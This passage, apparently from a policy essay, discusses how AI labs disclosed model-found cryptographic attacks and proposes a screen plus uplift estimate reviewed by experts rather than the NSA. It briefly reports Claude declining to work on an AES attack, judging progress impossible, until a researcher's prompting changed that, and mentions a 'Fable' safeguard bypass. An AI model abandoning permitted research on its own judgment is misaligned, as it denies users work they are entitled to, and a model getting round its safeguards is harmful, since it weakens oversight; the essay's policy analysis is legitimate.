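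Judging outputs one at a time also misses the uplift from the model itself. The HAWK attack is useless to a criminal, but access to a model that can find such an attack for $100,000 with a non-expert supervising might help a criminal far more than any single paper the model writes.

### What the finders revealed

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these results in different ways. OpenAI published the Unique Games proof in full. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the government and industry partners, and published everything on 28 July. Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers two weeks with the lattice results before the panel's assessment appeared on 30 November.

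The two companies confirmed only that the December weaknesses existed. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not name the affected systems. The agency told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

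Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, recommended that people who find a practical attack announce that it exists, withhold the details, and give the world a grace period to change systems (Tangermann 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). This approach makes sense when many people need time to make repairs. HAWK's designers could protect everyone by withdrawing their proposal, but replacing the internet's older cryptography will take years. An executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by mid-2027.

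A grace period can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later.

Saying too little also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that "rattled markets". The German cybersecurity agency had to investigate a claim that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a critique of the secrecy, the security expert Soghoian (2026) argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. NIST (2026) did say on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, so people at least knew which standards to move to.

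Announcing that a cipher has a flaw can help an attacker, even if the announcement contains no mathematics. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attack on AES, the model wouldn't engage with the problem because it considered progress impossible. It began looking for new ideas after a researcher wrote that models tend to give up for this reason and need prompting. Knowing that a weakness exists could similarly keep a capable rival lab from abandoning the right idea.

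A finder can sometimes prove that an attack works without revealing it. Someone who can factor 2,048-bit numbers could publish the factors of a well-known challenge number, which anyone could check by multiplication without learning the method. For an attack that no existing machine can run, such as a program for a future quantum computer, the finder would need a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. The finder would commit to a hidden program, then prove that it gives correct answers on test inputs and stays under a stated number of operations. Either kind of proof would have been more convincing than the rumours of November, but hostile governments would also have learned from it that the search was worth funding.

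### A screen followed by an estimate

Since each test fails differently, a combination might do better. One version has two steps:

1. Check whether the output concerns a specific system that people rely on, or whether a machine can run it against such a system. If neither is true, release it.
2. For the rest, estimate the uplift for a named class of actor over a stated baseline, and compare it with the time the system's owners need to repair or replace it.

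A reviewer applying the first step would release the Unique Games proof, including its Lean file, because the file runs but does not attack anything. The reviewer would also release both forms of HAWK, because nobody relied on the scheme. A reviewer could decide these cases in minutes without reading the proofs.

The RSA findings, the Fable demonstration and the December weaknesses go on to the second step. If the named actor for RSA is a criminal group with $5 million, the saving in the earlier example could bring a key within its budget. That uplift is real, but owners can already switch to longer keys, so notice followed by publication seems right. The estimated uplift from the Fable demonstration is close to zero if the baseline includes the eight other models that could write it. Officials also worry about what else the bypass might unlock, but that concern is about the model, which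 needs its own assessment. The December weaknesses appear to justify withholding the method for now, although outsiders can't check this.

The word "or" in the first step matters because a screen that required an output to be both specific and executable would release a HAWK-style paper about a cipher in daily use. Such a paper doesn't run, but an expert can use its abstract content.

The looser screen would still miss the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which names no system and is not itself an attack. A developer could have a model search for attacks that follow from each new theorem. At HAWK's price of $100,000, doing so for each of the 376 papers that Birch counts on OpenAI's October list would have cost about $38 million. The developer would spend far less by searching only when a theorem contradicts an assumption behind a published argument for a system's security, but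 would then miss any theorem that helps attackers in a way nobody foresaw.

A screen is necessary because the second step needs scarce experts. Suppose a lab's models produce 1,000 new results a month and each takes two people a month to check, as the AES attack did. Checking everything would need 2,000 people. If the screen sends 2% of the results to the experts, 40 people are enough.

### Who would make the estimate

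The strongest objection is that a rule like this gives officials the kind of power that Judge Fletcher criticised in *Bernstein*. Estimates of uplift are uncertain and take a long time to make. If permission to publish depends on them, whoever makes them can delay a result for months or favour one lab over another, and can always describe a danger that might materialise.

Reports about the NSA illustrate this worry. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, and that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly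 two months. Some foreign cryptographers risked losing access to their own work. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the NSA has disputed that it asked for a pause.

If the sources are right, the labs stopped work without a published rule, a deadline or a court being involved. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications but breaks foreign ones, so it may benefit when a flaw stays secret. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still said the government was right to make these decisions, given its strong interest in encryption.

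The best reply is to take the estimate away from the agency and limit how long it can delay publication. CIRG, a group of 21 experts from leading institutions, offers a model. It formed amid the November rumours (Otto 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Some of its members received Anthropic's lattice results on 16 November, and the group published its assessment 14 days later. The assessment named the affected standards, gave a sense of the cost, stated its main assumptions and recommended what users should do. A law could require such an assessment within 30 days and allow publication if none arrived. Officials who wanted a longer delay would have to persuade a judge, as *Freedman* requires of film censors.

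Cryptography suits this procedure better than biology does, because experts already express the strength of an attack as a number of steps and can often test it on a small key. If an estimate names a system, an actor and a baseline, other experts can also check it and show where it is wrong, which they could not do with the vague standard that Fletcher criticised. The older tests involve discretion too, since Posey's conviction rested on experts' opinions about what counted as "general".

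Thirty days would have been enough for HAWK, but replacing a flawed cipher that half the internet uses takes years, and courts tolerate only brief restraints on speech. A lab can choose to keep its method secret for that long, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing, which makes an order unnecessary. The difficult case is a finder who wants to publish, or one abroad whom American rules don't reach. Geo News quotes Soghoian on the NSA's plans, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and cites some estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.
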